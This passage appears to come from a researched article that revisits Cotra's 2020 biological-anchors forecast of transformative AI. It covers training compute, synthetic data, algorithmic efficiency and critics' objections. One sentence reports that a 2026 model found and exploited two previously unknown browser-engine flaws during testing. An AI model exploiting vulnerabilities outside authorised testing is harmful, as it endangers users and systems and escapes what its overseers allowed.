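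The proportions mattered most for textbook-style text. A mixture with one third textbook-style text did better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two thirds did worse. A scaling law for text can therefore describe synthetic data, but its constants depend on the mixture. Because every model had the same size, these results don't show the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

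Developers now use synthetic text on a large scale. The Decoder reports in *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital to build an open reasoning model* that the training data for one model of about 400 billion parameters included over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. The data released with *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes 5.3 terabytes of web and question-answering text and about 16 terabytes of other material, much of it worked solutions, reasoning and rewritten text.

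If each generation of models learns mainly from synthetic text produced by the previous one, their output can become increasingly uniform and unrealistic, though mixing in human text reduces the problem. Villalobos and colleagues find synthetic data most promising where a program can check the results, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

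Reinforcement learning also produces its own data, because the model learns from its own attempts. The supply depends on compute and on having enough suitable tasks, not on the amount of existing text. A scaling law fitted to text training cannot describe this kind of training, because the data changes as the model improves and success rates follow different curves from loss.

### Training compute when data is limited

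In the usual conversion, data grows with the parameter count as N^γ, so training compute grows as N^(1+γ). If the text runs out and the number of passes is fixed, the data stops growing and compute rises only in proportion to N. Training a brain-sized model for four passes over 100 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^29 FLOP, a fifteenth of the 1.1 × 10^31 that Chinchilla's ratio gives.

The model trained at that lower figure would have a higher loss. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and Muennighoff and colleagues' effective data, its loss would be 0.014 nats above the floor instead of 0.008, even without a penalty for overfitting. A model with about a quarter of the parameters could reach the same loss with 4 × 10^29 FLOP if it had 9.5 × 10^14 fresh tokens. But no model could get within 0.008 nats of the floor by training on the 100 trillion tokens four times, because the data term alone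 would be almost 0.010. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the fitted floor, so a forecaster cannot use them to judge whether the model would lack any important ability.

If the developer generates the missing text, the total compute goes up instead. A dense model with N_g parameters uses about 2N_g FLOP to write one token, so generating D tokens and training on them takes

(6N + 2N_g) × D.

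If a model that is also brain-sized generates all 6 × 10^15 tokens, the total compute rises by a third, to 1.4 × 10^31 FLOP. If the developer keeps only one generated token in ten, the total is 4.7 × 10^31 FLOP. A smaller model could write the text with less compute, but the tests so far do not show how much a brain-sized model would learn from it.

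## How the 2020 estimates compare with what has happened

Cotra's medians are estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. They range from 10^28 FLOP for the lifetime anchor to 10^41 for the evolution anchor, with 10^31 for a brain-sized model that learns from fast feedback. GPT-3, published in 2020, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Developers have since increased training compute more than a thousandfold and improved their algorithms, and both changes have narrowed the gap to the medians.

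### Training compute and parameter counts since 2020

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Few developers publish their totals, so most of the figures below are outside estimates. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in 2026, appear in Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, traces the same series of figures to Epoch AI, which is also the direct source of the figure for xAI's Grok 4.

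| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 5.4 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 | 4.0 |

Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) allows a rough check on the last row. It reports that OpenAI used 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Each chip would have to average about 10^15 FLOP/s to reach 10^27 FLOP in that time, which is plausible for current hardware. That would be 1 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, ten to twenty times the 10^17 that Cotra called optimistic for 2020. At that price, 10^31 FLOP would still cost $5 to $10 trillion.

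Training compute has not grown steadily from one model to the next. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, although its total spending on research compute went up.

Parameter counts have grown much more slowly, and developers of the largest models mostly keep them secret. The largest published count in the earlier tables, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion, is less than four times GPT-3's. Internazionale reports only that the largest models have trillions of parameters. If that means between 2 and 10 trillion, a brain-sized model would be 30 to 150 times larger.

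This gap is partly the result of developers' choices. If they had kept to Kaplan and colleagues' compute rule, twice Astra's compute would have been enough to train a brain-sized model, though a badly undertrained one. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of how close developers are to the model Cotra had in mind.

### What the models can do

Astra does a great deal of skilled intellectual work with a ten-thousandth of the compute that Cotra's short-horizon case requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that during testing the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws in the engine of Google's browser.

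Astra is less reliable at ordinary office work. It scored 59.3 percent on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on one that requires automating a multi-step workflow. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions and that people can nearly always solve, it scored 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard set-up, which deletes that reasoning after every move, it scored 62.7 percent.

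Cotra's estimates were for a transformative model, and nobody has built one yet, so the record cannot refute a median of 10^31 FLOP. It directly shows only that about 10^27 FLOP has not yet been enough, as nearly all of her anchors implied. The exception is the lifetime anchor before she raised it to allow for inefficient learning. That raw figure was 10^24 FLOP, and Astra used a thousand times as much.

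A transformative model may not require 10^31 FLOP of training. If 10^28 FLOP turns out to be enough, the brain-sized anchors will have been far too high. A dense model with 5 trillion parameters, running at human reading speed, does about 4.5 × 10^13 FLOP per subjective second, around a twentieth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. A sparse model of that size would do less. If models of this size already solve problems that defeat most mathematicians, a model may not need a brain's rate of computation to match people at many kinds of work.

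### How better algorithms lower the requirement

A scaling law is fitted to one way of building and training networks. When researchers find a better method, a model reaches the same loss with less compute, and the old curve overstates the compute needed. If the new method reduces the compute needed by a constant factor k, training with compute C gives the same loss as the old method did with k × C. Epoch AI calls k the compute efficiency gain and k × C the *effective compute*.

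Cotra allowed for this by lowering her medians each year. She assumed that the requirement would halve every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor and every 2 years for the evolution anchor, which are the two ends of her range. For the brain-sized model, it would halve every 3 years with short horizons and every 2 years with medium or long ones. On average, this is an improvement of about 30 percent a year. She also capped the total decline by 2100 at about two orders of magnitude for the short-horizon requirement and about four for the long-horizon one.

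Epoch AI's later estimate, from language models, is an improvement of about 200 percent a year, so the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year. Over the six years since 2020, 30 percent a year multiplies effective compute by 4.8, and 200 percent a year multiplies it by about 730. The table applies both rates to a training run of 10^27 FLOP.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Remaining gap, no progress | At 30% a year | At 200% a year |
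|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 1.0 | 0.3 | passed by 1.9 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 11.1 |

The gaps are in orders of magnitude. At the faster rate, Astra's effective compute is 7 × 10^29 FLOP, only a factor of 14 below the short-horizon median. Algorithmic progress would also have exceeded the two orders of magnitude that Cotra allowed for the short-horizon anchor over the whole century.

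Combining such a gain with a fixed parameter count is awkward. Researchers measure k as a saving in total compute for a given loss, and a developer can take the saving as fewer parameters, less data or both. Split equally between parameters and data, a 730-fold saving would shrink the brain-sized model 27-fold, to about 10^13 parameters, which is at or just above the size of today's largest models. If the parameter count stays at 3 × 10^14, the whole saving has to come from using less data, which nobody has shown to be possible.

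### How far the gains depend on scale

Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published models that language models needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 for the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this gain had come from. They took a small modern transformer, reversed individual improvements such as its optimizer or the way it encodes word order, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

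Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time) to transformers, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. After adding published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of about 76 at this scale, almost 300 times less than the estimate they started from.

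They next trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformers' loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose that the loss above the floor is c_1 × C^(−e_1) for the old design and c_2 × C^(−e_2) for the new one. Setting the old design's loss at compute C equal to the new design's loss at C/f, and solving for the saving f, gives

f = (c_1/c_2)^(1/e_2) × C^(1 − e_1/e_2).

A new design reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale if its scaling exponent equals the old design's, and by a factor that grows as a power of compute if its exponent is larger. In the experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to come within 3.4 nats of the loss floor, and 29 times as much to come within 2.5 nats. Older and newer transformers had nearly equal exponents, so the smaller improvements between them probably save about the same factor at any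 scale.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, these trends give a 352-fold compute saving from switching to transformers, 3.7-fold from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' split with Chinchilla's, and 2.6-fold from everything else. The combined saving is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. In logarithmic terms, the first two changes, whose value depends on scale, account for 88 percent of the total.

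The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. If it trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it used about 10^17 FLOP, so the figure of 352 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent, and that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning. The finding that gains depend on scale is better supported than the estimate of their size.

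The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline algorithm. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, only because the models grow. The same series shows a constant twofold saving relative to an ordinary dense transformer, with no annual progress. Cotra's medians assume the algorithms of 2020, when GPT-3 was already a transformer, so a rate that includes the switch from LSTMs could greatly overstate the progress that counts towards her anchors.

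For the later improvements, Gundlach and colleagues' published estimates are a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.68 for tokenizers and up to 3 for data, which multiply to about 10. They also cite an estimate that the reasoning models developed since 2024 are equivalent to another factor of 10 in pretraining compute. Together these would put Astra's effective compute at about 10^29 FLOP, two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon median, although overlaps between the improvements would lower that figure. This calculation leaves out Chinchilla's split, which does not reduce the compute needed to train a model of fixed size.

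Differences in algorithms may also explain why evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, even though xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers had made.

### Alexander's review of the forecast

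In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander examines why Cotra's forecast reached a date that now looks about twenty years too late, even though its premises were mostly sound. He finds that the scaling laws have mostly held, that progress has come from larger data centres, and that Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well. The largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress.

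In his comparison, Cotra and her successor Tom Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, the product of 3.6-fold growth in actual compute and a threefold gain from algorithms. The forecast assumed a 30 percent gain from algorithms, so it implied growth in actual compute of about 2.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for about three quarters of the error. If actual compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI now reports, algorithms' share of the error falls to about three fifths.

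Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had thought about least. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70 percent a year. She lowered this to 30 percent because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Her adjustment explains about a third of the difference between 30 percent and the later estimate of 200 percent for language models. The rest is the difference between the rates for image classifiers and language models, which Alexander attributes to the difficulty of the task, since an easy benchmark has less room for improvement.

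He took the newer growth rates from John Croxton's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, and says that with those rates the model predicts human-level AI in 2030. But the new growth rates alone move the date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. It reaches about 2030 only after Croxton also cuts the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, because he judges that the models of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research. This cut matters as much as the new growth rates, and it changes the quantity the biological anchors were meant to supply.

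Alexander also claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. Simple arithmetic partly supports him. He puts the distance from GPT-3 to the target at about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold growth a year, covering that distance takes 22 years, and raising only the algorithmic rate cuts this to 13, which gives 2033. But algorithms would then have to improve by more than six orders of magnitude, beyond even the five that Cotra allowed for the evolution anchor, so getting to 2033 also requires removing her limits on algorithmic progress.

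His argument about horizons is less convincing. He argues that the seconds-long horizon is ruled out because models can already do tasks that take people hours without being transformative. But Cotra's H concerns training samples and does not directly measure the longest task a model can do afterwards. Developers have so far trained models mostly by predicting single tokens, and those models now do work that takes people hours. If anything, this favours short horizons. No one has tested the short-horizon anchor itself, which requires 10^31 FLOP.

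### Cotra's revisions and later models

Cotra's original median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022, despite Chinchilla's result, she moved it to about 2040. Alexander supposes that her median is now even earlier.

Other forecasters kept her framework but changed parts of it. According to Alexander, Davidson's 2023 model added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Epoch AI's GATE model also adopts the biological anchors method, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

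The same history shows that precise anchors have helped little so far. In 1988, Moravec predicted from the brain's rate of computation that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each used the same kind of comparison to predict the late 2020s. Those two forecasts are closer to current expectations than Cotra's, although neither included the computation needed for training. A forecast can be about right because several errors cancel, so an accurate date is weak evidence for the method behind it.

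### Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, objected that brains and machines use computation differently. The brain evolved with slow, noisy cells, while programmers build networks from fast, exact arithmetic. If he is right, a forecaster can infer very little about how many operations one needs from how many the other uses. He also expected researchers to find new methods that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent.

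Cotra's conversion partly addresses this by including a tenfold adjustment and three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. These allowances cover a difference in efficiency of roughly that size, but they don't help if the relation between the two kinds of computation changes whenever someone invents a better architecture.

The evidence so far goes against Yudkowsky's prediction about new methods. Alexander counts only one important bend in the trends since 2020, which came when developers began to let models reason at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that its index of model capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. Alexander does not think this is the kind of break Yudkowsky predicted. The reasoning models are still transformers, and developers still improve them by adding compute.

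Yudkowsky's conclusion about dates has held up better. He argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find faster ones first, so transformative AI should come sooner than Cotra's median either way. Alexander agrees with the conclusion but notes that current methods themselves advanced faster than Cotra had assumed. The core of the objection remains unresolved. Today's models do expert work with far less computation per subjective second than a brain, which suggests that the anchors are too high, but they needed vastly more text than any person reads.

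### nostalgebraist's objection to the inputs

nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's long report depended on a few weak inputs. In his view the main one was Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computation. If it continues for long enough, almost any requirement becomes affordable in the end, and the biology makes little difference. He added, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers.

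Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the report is still useful because it calculates when the compute will be available if prices keep falling. Moore's law has also mattered less than nostalgebraist expected. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training the leading models rises 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar improves by only 49 percent a year. Higher spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale.

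Spending cannot keep growing at that pace for long. If both trends continue, developers will reach 10^31 FLOP in a little under six years, with a training run that costs about a trillion dollars. The medium-horizon median is another three and a half orders of magnitude higher. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would have to close most of that gap, so Moore's law would then matter about as much as nostalgebraist thought.

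His passing remark about algorithms turned out to be the more important criticism. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, made a related point about two years after the report. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and thought her model was overconfident because it used fixed values for core inputs such as algorithmic efficiency and the rate at which compute gets cheaper. Cotra gave readers a tool for changing these values, but her published distribution left them fixed. As a result, it implied a less than 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive by the date Alexander now considers the current median forecast.
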